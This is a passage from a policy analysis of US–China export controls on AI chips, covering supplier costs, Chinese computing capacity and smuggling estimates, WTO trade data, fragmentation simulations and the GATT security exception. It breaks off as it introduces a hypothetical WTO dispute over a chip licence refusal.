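According to CSIS, the United States and China both began to use export controls as leverage in 2025. After President Trump announced very high tariffs on 2 April, China required licences for rare earth exports to all countries. In mid-May the US Commerce Department clarified its rules on Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and China stopped all rare earth exports. The United States then restricted exports of chip-design software and of ethane, a raw material for plastics, and suspended licences for machine tools and aviation equipment.

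In June, China agreed to license rare earths, and the United States agreed to lift its new controls and allow sales of the H20. Lutnick said that renewed Nvidia sales had been necessary to restart the Chinese shipments, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

This happened again in the autumn. In late September the United States extended its export restrictions on listed companies to their subsidiaries. Two weeks later China claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does for goods made with American technology under its foreign direct product rule. Both governments soon suspended these measures for a year.

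CSIS argues that once a government trades away its export controls, it can no longer use them to protect national security, because allies will not accept losses for a measure that Washington might drop in its next trade deal. American officials had previously changed controls only when the threat or the technology changed.

A measure can have a security purpose even if a government is willing to bargain it away, as governments have done with missiles in arms-control treaties. Two more useful tests are whether the measure addressed a threat before it became useful in negotiations, and whether the government gained security in return for giving it up. The ethane control fails the first test, since CSIS sees no clear security reason for it. The H20 control is harder to judge. The chip was no less powerful in July than in April, but American arms manufacturers need rare earths, so Washington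 may have accepted one risk to reduce another.

The H20 restriction meets Floyd's test for securitisation if officials imposed it because of the danger they described, even though Washington later gave it up in a deal. The deal gives foreign governments a reason to doubt the next US warning, whatever officials believed when they imposed the restriction.

The motive for the November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips is unclear. CSIS found that after the autumn truce the United States had in effect stopped taking export-control actions that might affect China. The new rule appeared less than a week after the suspension of the subsidiaries rule was due to end. This timing could mean that the truce had delayed a genuine security measure, or that Washington wanted something new to bargain with. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super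 Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The National Security Council's role suggests a security motive, but the Treasury's suggests an economic one, so the rule's authorship does not settle the question.

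### What controls cost American suppliers

The most detailed study of the cost to American companies is the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024). It uses a commercial database of suppliers and customers to identify the American suppliers of 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes that BIS had put on its lists.

To estimate what would have happened without a listing, the study compared each affected supplier with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, but not to a listed customer. It followed both groups from three years before the listing to three years after. Any fall in the affected suppliers' revenue relative to that of the comparison firms was attributed to the export control.

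Affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their workforce by 6.6 per cent. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level, while capital spending did not change significantly. The balance-sheet data covered 655 firms, 126 of them affected.

The suppliers also gave up more Chinese business than the law required. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, perhaps because they feared these customers would pass goods on or be listed next. They did not make up for the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

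Crosignani and colleagues measured the effect on share prices by comparing each supplier's actual return around a listing with the return predicted from how its shares normally moved with the market. Across 250 listings and 156 suppliers, returns within 20 days averaged 2.5 percentage points below the prediction. The shortfall amounted to $857 million in market value for the average supplier and about $130 billion in total.

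These estimates would overstate the loss to American industry as a whole if comparison firms won some of the lost business, and understate it if those firms also lost Chinese orders because customers feared future controls. The share-price data end in 2022, so they mostly reflect the listing of companies such as Huawei and provide little evidence about the later limits on AI chips. An AI chip maker with more orders than it can fill may find new customers much more easily than the average supplier in the study did.

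More recent evidence is less rigorous. In March 2026 CSIS surveyed semiconductor and information technology companies. More than half said licence reviews took over 180 days on average, and 54 per cent said they had lost business because of delays. The survey had no comparison group, and companies that dislike the controls have a reason to stress their losses.

There is little sign so far that lost sales have weakened American firms' research. Abiri cites a CSIS analysis of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation. Supporters of controls also argue in CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* that a company's position relative to its foreign competitors matters more than its lost sales.

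That reply depends on other countries' suppliers obeying similar rules. Crosignani and colleagues found that non-American suppliers to listed Chinese companies increased their revenue after the listings, as Ding and Dafoe had warned they might. The listed companies also found new Chinese suppliers, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed.

### What an earlier control did to Chinese innovation

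The best evidence on how export controls affect Chinese innovation comes from a 2007 US restriction on exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS had proposed to cover 77 categories of physical goods but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the control's effect by comparing Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 restricted categories with firms that had imported only the 18 dropped ones.

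Chinese imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent of their earlier average. Imports from the whole world fell by 55.4 per cent, so Chinese firms did not fully replace the American goods with imports from elsewhere. The affected firms spent 49.1 per cent more on research and development than the comparison firms and applied for 41.3 per cent more patents. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, patent applications for related technology more than quadrupled.

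The 18 dropped categories are a good but imperfect comparison. BIS chose them based on their military importance, the size of American exports and whether other countries sold them. Firms that needed the restricted goods may have worked in fields that the Chinese government already wanted to promote, where patenting would have risen anyway. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for each firm's earlier growth, research spending and patents.

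The study is good evidence that controls can increase research effort. However, a patent application does not show that a new product works as well as the American one, and a fourfold increase can start from a very low number. Advanced AI chips are harder to copy than most of the goods on the 2007 list because they require machines that China cannot buy or make, so the same increase in research might produce much less.

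### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimates how much computing power Huawei produces by adding up the memory available for its chips. Each leading AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies make only in small quantities. The estimate for 2026 is 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory, 430,000 with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and 320,000 of a newer type, a quarter of which also use smuggled memory.

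Huawei's output comes to 1.5 million chips, against 5.9 million from Nvidia, whose chips are also far more powerful. In H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing performance, Huawei produces 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's total is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. If Huawei could use only Chinese memory, that figure could stay near 1 per cent until 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' earlier paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* also put the figure for 2026 at 4 per cent, even with generous assumptions about Huawei's production.

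Customers care about more than processing performance. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's newest chip may move as much data per dollar as Nvidia's B300, which matters when a finished model is answering users' questions. Huawei also connects 384 chips into one system to make up for the weakness of each chip. But Nvidia's better software lets customers use more of a chip's theoretical performance.

Estimates of the computing power China can use differ because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely, and puts the share at about an eighth.

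Smuggled chips are the least certain part of estimates of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses two methods. The first adds up the chips that left legal supply chains according to indictments and news reports, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each one sells.

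The first estimate depends on what share of smuggling the authorities and journalists detect. Epoch AI estimates this share at between 10 and 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two earlier estimates, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and ChinaTalk, were broadly similar. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's black-market estimate follows the CNAS method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent studies would be.

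Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also describes trade data consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and may have Chinese owners. These amounts may include some of the same chips as the indictments and news reports, so adding them to the estimate of 660,000 could count some chips twice.

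None of these estimates shows what would have happened in China without export controls. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese share of computing power has fallen, but American cloud companies were spending record sums on data centres, which alone would have reduced China's share. To measure the effect of the controls, a researcher would also need to know how many more chips Chinese companies would have bought without them.

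### Preserving a lead or speeding up substitution

Supporters of controls point to China's low production, while critics point to its growing effort. Both can be right, because a company can work much harder and still lack the machines it needs. The remaining question is how long the shortage will last.

The chip controls consist of two bans that affect Huawei in opposite ways. The ban on selling Nvidia's best chips to China gives Huawei customers it might not otherwise have. The ban on advanced equipment and memory limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. Epoch AI's production estimates identify the parts that Huawei lacks, so they are strong evidence for the equipment and memory controls but provide much less evidence about the ban on chip sales.

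Chinese brands are replacing Nvidia in China, as critics say. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its main AI chip, while Chinese customers legally received about a million from Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Tom's Hardware later reported that Chinese makers had delivered 1.65 million AI chips and that Nvidia's share of the market had dropped below 60 per cent. *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) adds that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion.

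These sales do not show that China can make the chips by itself, because Huawei's leading chip in 2025 contained processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. American policy caused only part of the shift to Chinese chips. Beijing also restricted imports of the H20 after Washington had allowed them again, and it urged data centres to buy Chinese chips.

Critics of the export controls most often point to DeepSeek as a company that learned to do more with fewer chips. Abiri cites a Brookings article's argument that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress in this way. But DeepSeek trained its best-known models on Nvidia chips, and SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed its next model. Developers with plenty of chips can also adopt the efficient methods DeepSeek published, so those methods do not remove the advantage of having more computing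 power.

The shortage of memory should ease first. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028. After that, the controls' effect will depend mainly on lithography machines, which Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to produce at the required standard before 2030. A Chinese breakthrough, a change in Dutch policy or the kind of theft that weakened CoCom's controls could make this engineering forecast wrong.

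Export controls that are soon lifted may be the worst option for preserving the American lead in AI. When the United States cut off China's access to chip-design software in 2025, the Chinese government moved funding to domestic software companies. The ban ended after a few weeks, but CSIS reports that China's new urgency about developing its own software outlasted it. American suppliers now face better-funded Chinese competitors.

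## What trade data and economic simulations show

If securitising AI weakens the trading system, countries should increasingly trade with political allies rather than rivals, and AI goods should be among the first affected. So far, trade in AI goods is booming, even though the share of world trade on most-favoured-nation (MFN) terms is lower than before 2025.

### AI goods in world trade

The WTO tracks trade in what it calls AI-enabling goods. The list includes chips, servers, telecommunications equipment and about 100 other products, many of which also have uses outside AI. Keaten (2025) reports in *WTO says AI-related buying binge and a spike in US imports* that these goods made up 15 per cent of world trade but 42 per cent of its growth in the first half of 2025.

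Multiplying the share of AI goods in trade by their growth rate gives a rough check on these figures. PYMNTS's *WTO Says AI-Related Goods Drove 43% of Global Trade Growth* puts the growth in AI goods at nearly 20 per cent. Goods that make up 15 per cent of trade and grow by 20 per cent add 3 percentage points to total growth. If those 3 points are 42 per cent of all growth, world trade must have grown by about 7 per cent.

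The WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026), published in March, gives lower total growth of 6.1 per cent, of which AI goods contributed 2.6 percentage points. The rough check comes out too high because it uses AI goods' share of trade after they had grown. In the first half of 2024 they were worth about $1.6 trillion, roughly 13 per cent of trade, and a year later they had grown by about 20 per cent to $1.92 trillion. Multiplying the 13 per cent share by the 20 per cent growth gives the WTO's 2.6 points.

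These figures measure value in dollars. The volume of trade, which leaves out price changes, grew by 4.9 per cent in the same period, according to the WTO's *AI goods and frontloading lift world trade in 2025* (2025). There are no volume figures for AI goods, as Xinhua's *WTO says global goods trade growth exceeds expectations in Q1* (2026) notes, so their share of the volume growth is unknown.

| Period | Growth in AI goods | Growth in all goods | AI goods' share of the growth |
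|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 20% | 6.1% | 42–43% |
| All of 2025, March 2026 estimate | 21.9% | 7% | 42% |
| First half of 2026, October 2026 estimate | 67% | 15% | 47% |

The October estimate probably covers a narrower group of goods. If AI goods accounted for 47 per cent of a 15 per cent rise in trade, they added about 7 percentage points. At a growth rate of 67 per cent, they must have made up only 10 or 11 per cent of trade a year earlier, not 15 per cent. Keaten (2026), in *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%*, also quotes Robert Staiger, the WTO's chief economist, as saying that trade in AI goods grew by 31 per cent in 2025, well above the March figure of 21.9 per cent. Growth has clearly accelerated, but comparing 21.9 with 67 per cent exaggerates the acceleration.

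In October 2026 the WTO raised its forecast for that year's growth in goods trade volume from 1.9 to 3.9 per cent. Reuters' *WTO upgrades goods trade forecast as AI boom offsets Middle East disruption* (2026) reports that demand for AI products helped offset the effects of the war with Iran. The WTO also credited the adaptation of supply chains to shortages of energy and fertiliser. In March it had estimated that AI trade would add only half a percentage point to the forecast if such trade stayed as strong as in 2025.

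AI investment affects trade this much because it relies heavily on imports. The March outlook cites estimates that imports account for 70 to 90 per cent of spending on computer equipment and AI, but less than 2 per cent of spending on construction. When investment shifts from construction to AI, trade therefore increases even if total investment stays the same.

AI goods' share of trade growth does not measure how much trade would have grown without AI. Investors might have spent some of the money on other imports. Trade in other goods also grew, by 4.9 per cent in 2025, partly because the price of gold rose. Some AI purchases came early because companies were stocking up before new tariffs. This partly explains why American semiconductor imports rose by 36 per cent in figures the WTO published in October 2025, according to *Global Trade Growth to Be Stronger Than Expected on AI Surge* (2025).

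The boom in AI trade is concentrated in a few places. Asia accounted for 62 per cent of trade in AI goods in 2025 and North America for 16 per cent. Taiwan's total exports rose by 35 per cent that year, five times as fast as world trade. The World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026* also finds that a few economies accounted for most of the export gains.

Customs records do not cover access to AI models or cloud computing, which are services. For example, the June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models did not stop any shipments of goods. An experimental WTO estimate puts the European Union's exports of "AI-enabled" services at $525 billion in 2024, up from $230 billion in 2022. But the estimate does not measure how much AI the EU sells. It counts services that companies produced with the help of AI, including transport and construction, so much of the increase reflects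 more companies using AI.

### The fall in trade between the United States and China

American imports from China fell by 29 per cent in 2025, according to the March outlook. China's share of American imports dropped from 13.8 to 9.3 per cent; it was above 20 per cent before the two countries' trade dispute began in 2018. Chinese records show a smaller fall in exports to the United States, of about 20 per cent, or $105 billion. China's exports to the rest of the world rose by $301 billion, with exports to Africa and South-East Asia growing especially fast.

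The chip controls cannot have caused this fall directly, because they limit what China buys and the figure measures what it sells. The decline in trade also began four years before the first controls on AI chips. The effect of the controls is hard to see in American export data too, because a chip that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan and that goes straight to China is not recorded as an American export.

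Tariffs are a much better explanation. By the end of February 2026 the average American tariff, weighted by trade, was 13.5 per cent, 11 percentage points higher than at the start of 2025. Chips, other semiconductors and data transmission equipment were exempt from most of the new tariffs. American imports of AI goods from all countries rose by 38.3 per cent in 2025, while imports of everything else fell by 1.2 per cent. The categories that shrank included cars, clothing, toys and paper, which have little to do with AI.

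AI policy may still have had an indirect effect. American suppliers gave up more Chinese customers than export controls required, and importers may also have left China because they expected new restrictions. Trade statistics cannot separate the effect of that expectation from the effect of the tariffs. A researcher could separate them by comparing goods that face the same tariff but differ in how likely they are to face security restrictions.

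Some Chinese goods may also reach American buyers through other countries. In 2025 the United States imported more from countries such as Viet Nam and Thailand, and many of these countries imported more from China. WTO economists and their partners found that such indirect trade offset only a small share of the decline in direct trade, but their data end in 2024, before the largest tariff increases.

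The WTO also checks for a wider split in trade by sorting countries into two hypothetical blocs based on their votes in the United Nations General Assembly. Since the war in Ukraine began, trade between the blocs has grown about 4 per cent more slowly than trade within them. The gap stopped widening in 2023 and 2024, then widened again in 2025, mostly because of the United States and China. Reuters reports that by October 2026 the split between the blocs had eased, but the United States and China were separating faster. The data therefore give much stronger evidence that these two countries are separating than that the world is dividing into blocs.

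### The share of trade on MFN terms

The WTO estimates that the share of world goods trade on most-favoured-nation (MFN) terms fell from about 80 per cent at the start of 2025 to 72 per cent, based on tariffs up to the end of February 2026. The estimate excludes trade within the European Union, which is a single customs area.

WTO economists make the estimate by working out which of each country's 2024 imports the latest tariffs would affect, so it does not track actual trade from month to month. They count whether a tariff differs from the MFN rate, not by how much. When the United States and China sharply reduced their tariffs on each other in May 2025, the MFN share did not change, because the remaining tariffs still differed from the MFN rate.

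The outlook dates some of the largest changes:

| Date | Change in the MFN share, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 5 April 2025 | −4.1 |
| 6 April to 18 August 2025 | −1.4 |
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | +1.0 |
| 20 February 2026 | +4.9 |
| 24 February 2026 | −3.4 |

These changes account for only 3 points of the 8-point fall. The WTO presents them as examples, so other tariff changes may explain some of the rest. The two estimates also use different data. The 80 per cent figure is based on imports in 2022, so part of the apparent fall may reflect changes in what countries traded between 2022 and 2024.

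Almost all of the fall in the share of trade on MFN terms seems to come from new tariffs. The outlook's breakdown shows that the share of trade facing special tariff measures rose from 2 to 11 per cent. A WTO text on the findings attributes the fall partly to greater use of preferential agreements, under which countries charge each other less than the MFN rate, but the share of trade on preferential terms slipped from 17 to 16 per cent.

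The official reason for a tariff can be a poor guide to its purpose, as two changes in February 2026 show. On 20 February the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use an emergency powers law to impose broad tariffs. Four days later the administration introduced largely similar tariffs under a law on balance-of-payments problems. A researcher who classified tariffs by their legal basis would conclude that an emergency had ended, although importers were paying much the same as before.

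Little evidence suggests that AI policy caused much of the fall. The new tariffs affect about a fifth of trade in vehicles, clothing, footwear and furniture, but at most 14 per cent in any of the five largest product categories, which include electronics and computing machinery. US tariffs justified on national security grounds have also had little effect on the overall MFN share. Between May and early August 2025, governments took a dozen tariff actions, including an expansion of these security tariffs, and together they moved the share by 0.06 points.

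The MFN share also does not measure the effect of export controls. If American officials refuse a licence to sell a chip to a Chinese company, they break with equal treatment, but no import takes place and no tariff changes. The United States could ban all chip sales to China without reducing the WTO's figure. The statistic is therefore good evidence that tariffs have become more discriminatory, but it does not show whether AI controls have weakened the MFN principle.

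A WTO monitoring report from late 2025 estimates that new trade restrictions over the previous year affected $2,966 billion of trade. Import restrictions accounted for $2,640 billion of this, about eight times the roughly $326 billion affected by restrictions on exports of all goods, including food and minerals. The comparison is rough, and it leaves out sales that earlier bans had already stopped.

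### How a fragmentation simulation works

Trade data cannot show what a much deeper split would cost, because none has happened since the WTO began. Economists use simulations instead. A typical one has four steps:

1. Project each country's output and trade if present policies continue. This is the baseline.
2. Assign countries to blocs, for example by their votes in the United Nations.
3. Make trade between the blocs more expensive, or so expensive that it stops.
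4. Let firms and households look for other suppliers, then compare the result with the baseline.

Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that many trade models share a simple formula for the effect on real income:

New income ÷ old income = (new domestic share ÷ old domestic share)^(−1/ε)

The domestic share is the fraction of a country's spending that goes to its own products. The trade elasticity, ε, measures how readily buyers switch between domestic and foreign products when the cost of trade changes. A high value means domestic products are good substitutes for foreign ones.

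Suppose a country spends 80 per cent of its income on its own products, and a split raises this to 90 per cent. The country's income falls by 5.7 per cent if the elasticity is 2, by 2.9 per cent if it is 4, and by 1.5 per cent if it is 8. The loss is therefore almost four times as large with an elasticity of 2 as with an elasticity of 8, and both values are plausible.

A model that uses one elasticity for all electronics treats the best AI chips as no harder to replace than ordinary circuit boards, so it may understate the cost of losing them.

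The formula leaves out what engineers learn from using foreign machines and components. A country that stops importing them may improve its own products more slowly. Some models include this effect by making each industry's productivity depend partly on the quality of its suppliers' technology. The loss then grows, because a small reduction in annual progress adds up over twenty years.

### What the simulations find

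In their IMF paper *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, Cerdeiro and colleagues (2021) study barriers to trade in high-tech goods between technology hubs such as the United States and China. They consider three kinds of damage: less trade, workers and capital in less productive industries, and slower spread of foreign knowledge. Many economies lose around 5 per cent of output in this scenario, which is closer to current AI policy than a ban on all trade would be. However, high-tech goods are still a much wider group than AI chips.

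*The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, a WTO paper by Góes and Bekkers (2022), simulates a world divided into a Western and an Eastern bloc. In the most severe scenario, trade between the blocs almost stops, and some regions suffer welfare losses of as much as 12 per cent. Poorer regions lose most because they have the most to learn from richer suppliers. When the model leaves out the spread of ideas through trade, the losses are much smaller and differ less between regions.

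The IMF's *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (Aiyar and colleagues, 2023) reviews the results of several models. Trade restrictions alone reduce world output by 0.2 per cent in a limited scenario and almost 7 per cent in a severe one. With technological decoupling as well, some countries lose 8 to 12 per cent of output. Because the review draws on earlier simulations, it is not independent evidence for their results.

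The WTO's *World Trade Report 2026*, published in September, compares two ways cooperation could break down by 2050. In one, the world splits into geopolitical blocs that cooperate internally but not with each other. In the other, countries cooperate only within groups based on free-trade agreements. The losses are 5.1 per cent of world output in the first case and 6.9 per cent in the second, according to an interview with Staiger, the WTO's chief economist (Chen 2026, *独家专访WTO首席经济学家*). If countries instead deepened cooperation, output would be about 3 per cent higher than the baseline.

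| Simulation | What breaks down | Whose loss | Loss of output or income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerdeiro and colleagues | High-tech trade between technology hubs | Many individual economies | About 5% |
| Góes and Bekkers | Almost all trade between two blocs | The worst-hit regions | Up to 12% |
| Aiyar and colleagues, limited | Some trade | The world | 0.2% |
| Aiyar and colleagues, severe | Much more trade | The world | Almost 7% |
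| World Trade Report 2026 | Cooperation between geopolitical blocs | The world | 5.1% |
| World Trade Report 2026 | Cooperation between free-trade groups | The world | 6.9% |

In the WTO's 2026 report, a split between political rivals such as the United States and China would cause smaller economic losses than a breakdown into free-trade groups. Countries on good political terms would also lose a great deal if they no longer followed common rules. Reuters' *WTO says global trade system at critical juncture, urges reform* (2026) reports that fragmentation would hit the poorest countries hardest, as Góes and Bekkers also found.

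### Why the estimates differ

The researchers differ most in how much trade they assume will stop. The severe scenario that Aiyar and colleagues report costs about 35 times as much as the limited one. Economists can agree about how trade works and still produce a gap this large, because the severe scenario stops far more trade.

Comparing a world average with the worst regional result adds to the confusion. One poor region can lose 12 per cent while the world as a whole loses much less, since large economies such as the United States can produce more of what they need. The simulations also cover different periods. Long-run models assume that workers and factories have had time to move into new industries, so they leave out much of the immediate disruption. If a blockade stopped chip exports from Taiwan, for instance, losses in the first year could be far larger than a long-run estimate.

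None of the figures is a forecast. Staiger told Chen that the 2026 report contains no judgment about which outcome is more likely. Researchers choose the blocs and barriers in these models, so the results cannot show whether securitising AI would lead governments to create them. The results are useful for judging how much would be at stake if restrictions spread from chips to most other goods, as CoCom's lists spread to ordinary computers.

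Current AI restrictions are much closer to the limited scenarios, because they cover a small part of trade and leave most countries free to buy. Supporters of chip controls could fairly add that the models include the economic cost of restricting trade but not the security benefits. A government that expects a control to prevent a war would accept a loss of 0.2 per cent of output, but the models do not estimate whether the control would prevent one.

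AI could also change the baseline. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* projects that AI could raise world trade by 34 to 37 per cent and world output by 12 to 13 per cent by 2040. Its scenarios differ in how far poorer countries catch up with richer ones in technology and policy. The narrow range reflects only these few assumptions, so it greatly understates how uncertain AI's effects are.

The fragmentation loss of 5 per cent and the AI gain of 12 per cent come from different baselines and different years, so subtracting one from the other does not give a reliable net gain. Restrictions could also shrink the AI gain, since the 2025 report treats access to chips and other inputs as one way for poorer economies to benefit from AI. A better estimate would model the loss and the gain together, with advanced chips as a separate product that few countries can make. Researchers could then compare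 a ban on the best chips with a ban on all electronics, and see how the loss changes if China learns to make its own advanced chips.

### Why AI trade can grow while the rules weaken

Rules on equal treatment govern who may trade and on what terms, not how much they trade. Suppose a company sells ten AI chips to each of ten countries. Its government then bans sales to one of them, while demand in the other nine doubles. The company's sales rise by 80 per cent, from 100 chips to 180, even though one country has lost all access.

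Something similar seems to be happening with AI. As long as chip makers can sell everything they produce, a chip that cannot go to China will go to a data centre elsewhere, so the control has little effect on the world total. *押宝AI爆发式增长，WTO首席经济学家解析关税为何对全球贸易冲击有限* (Feng, 2026) reports that East and South-East Asian economies supply most exports of AI goods and that North America is the main source of demand. Trade along this route can boom even if China has a severe shortage.

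Securitisation may even increase AI trade. A government that wants its country to lead in AI has reason to keep imported chips and servers cheap, and the United States exempted many of them when it raised other tariffs. If a government also subsidises data centres, much of the equipment will come from abroad. Countries that fear dependence on American cloud companies may build their own data centres and import the same equipment. But private companies have paid for most of the boom, so rivalry between states probably explains only a small part of it.

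Businesses have also found ways around the tariffs. Staiger told Feng that trade between some pairs of countries had fallen, but that these countries were trading more with others. In his view, the tariff changes of 2026 affected world trade much less than AI or the conflict in the Middle East did. According to the WTO's monitoring report, governments also introduced measures to make trade easier, which covered $2,090 billion of goods, while new restrictions affected $2,966 billion.

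Strong trade figures are weak evidence that the trading system is healthy, because total trade can rise while a country singled out by a larger one loses its market. Rules matter most to countries in that position. Johanna Hill, a deputy head of the WTO, said in October 2026 that the system had proved resilient but was not necessarily robust, according to Xinhua's *WTO raises 2026 global merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9 pct* (2026).

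The AI boom may also be hiding some of the damage from tariffs. In the last quarter of 2025, a fall in American imports of non-AI goods took 11.4 percentage points off annual import growth, partly because companies had stocked up earlier. Growing imports of AI goods made up for much of this. In October 2026, Staiger saw no sign that AI investment was about to slow, but warned that if it did, trade growth could slow too.

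## What WTO law allows and what has happened to its enforcement

A country cut off from AI chips by an export ban can challenge the ban at the WTO. The ban breaks the GATT unless the security exception covers it, and WTO panels say they can check whether it does. But since December 2019, any government that loses before a panel has been able to block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear appeals.

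### The security exception, clause by clause

Article XXI has three paragraphs. Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Paragraph (c) covers duties under the United Nations Charter, such as sanctions ordered by the Security Council. Most disputes concern paragraph (b), which Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, reprint in full. It allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided that the action fits one of three limbs:

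- The nuclear limb covers action relating to fissionable materials.
- The military-supply limb covers action relating to trade in arms, and to trade in other goods "carried on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".
- The emergency limb covers action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The WTO agreements on services and intellectual property contain almost the same clauses. The services agreement also requires members to inform each other as fully as possible of security measures and of when they end.

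### Who decides whether the exception applies

Governments disagree about how much of paragraph (b) the words "which it considers" govern. The words might let a member judge for itself only whether a measure is necessary, or also what its security interests are. On the widest reading, the member also decides whether there is an emergency. USTR, the office that represents the United States in trade disputes, argues that the exception is self-judging because "nothing" in the GATT prevents "any action" that a member considers necessary. If so, a panel could do little more than note that a government had invoked the exception. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, a law review article, argues that neither the text nor its context supports the American position.

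The drafting history supports the critics. In July 1947 a Dutch delegate asked what the proposed clause meant. The American delegate, whose government had drafted it, replied that an exception for anything related to security "would permit anything under the sun", and that countries might use it for commercial purposes. He added that nobody could deny a country at war the right to determine its own security interests.

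No panel interpreted the clause until Ukraine complained about Russia in 2016. Russia had stopped Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic from entering Russia directly from Ukraine. Some had to detour through Belarus, and Russia banned others altogether. Russia said the panel had no power to examine a security matter, and the United States also argued that the panel could not judge Russia's defence. WTO's *Russia* (2019), the panel's report, rejected both arguments. The panel reasoned that the three limbs would not limit members if each could decide for itself whether there was an emergency.

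The panel asked four questions:

1. Was there an emergency? The panel decides this for itself. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences alone do not qualify.
2. Did the member act during the emergency? This is a matter of dates.
3. Which essential security interests were at stake? The member defines them, but in good faith, and it must explain them in more detail the further the situation is from war.
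4. Could the measure plausibly protect those interests? The panel rejects only measures that have no believable connection to them. Whether the measure was necessary is for the member to judge.

Russia met all four conditions. The UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict, and restrictions at the border were obviously connected to it. Russia won the case, but the panel rejected its argument that panels cannot review a country's use of the exception. *Separating the political from the economic* calls the panel's plausibility test circular and argues for stricter review of the restrictions, though it accepts that the result fits the legal design of the clause.

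Later panels followed the same approach:

| Measure | Did the panel find an emergency? | Did the defence succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Russian limits on Ukrainian transit (2019) | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi measures against a Qatari broadcaster (2020) | Yes | In part |
| US steel and aluminium tariffs (2022) | No | No |
| US marking rule for Hong Kong goods (2022) | No | No |

The Saudi case shows that a measure can fail the plausibility test even in a real emergency. Saudi Arabia had cut relations with Qatar, and the panel accepted that stopping a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers could serve security. It did not accept Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a pirate service that was copying the broadcaster's programmes, because the refusal had no plausible link to the crisis.

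The steel case concerned tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium that President Trump imposed in 2018. The US Department of Defense had said that the armed forces needed only about 3 per cent of American production. The panel (WTO, 2022) found that the tariffs broke the United States' tariff commitments, and that exempting countries such as Australia and South Korea broke the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule. The United States cited a worldwide glut of steel as the emergency, but the panel did not accept that the glut was serious enough. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232 Tariffs* suggests that citing China or the war in Ukraine instead would probably not have changed the result.

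In the Hong Kong case, the United States required goods from Hong Kong to be labelled "China" after Beijing imposed a national security law on the territory in 2020. *United States—Origin Marking Requirement* (Chaisse and Olaoye, 2023) explains that the panel looked for a breakdown in relations and found none. No WTO member had cut diplomatic or economic ties with Hong Kong or China, and American tariffs on Hong Kong goods were much the same as before. The panel said the situation had not reached the "threshold of requisite gravity" (quoted in The Star, *WTO rules for Hong Kong in its trade dispute with US*, 2022).

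USTR (2022) rejected the steel rulings, saying the United States had held for more than 70 years that the WTO cannot review national security issues. It refused to remove the tariffs and later refused to drop the marking rule.

### Testing a ban on AI chips

Suppose the United States refuses a licence to sell 10,000 advanced AI chips to a Chinese cloud company but allows an identical order from Japan. China complains to the WTO.

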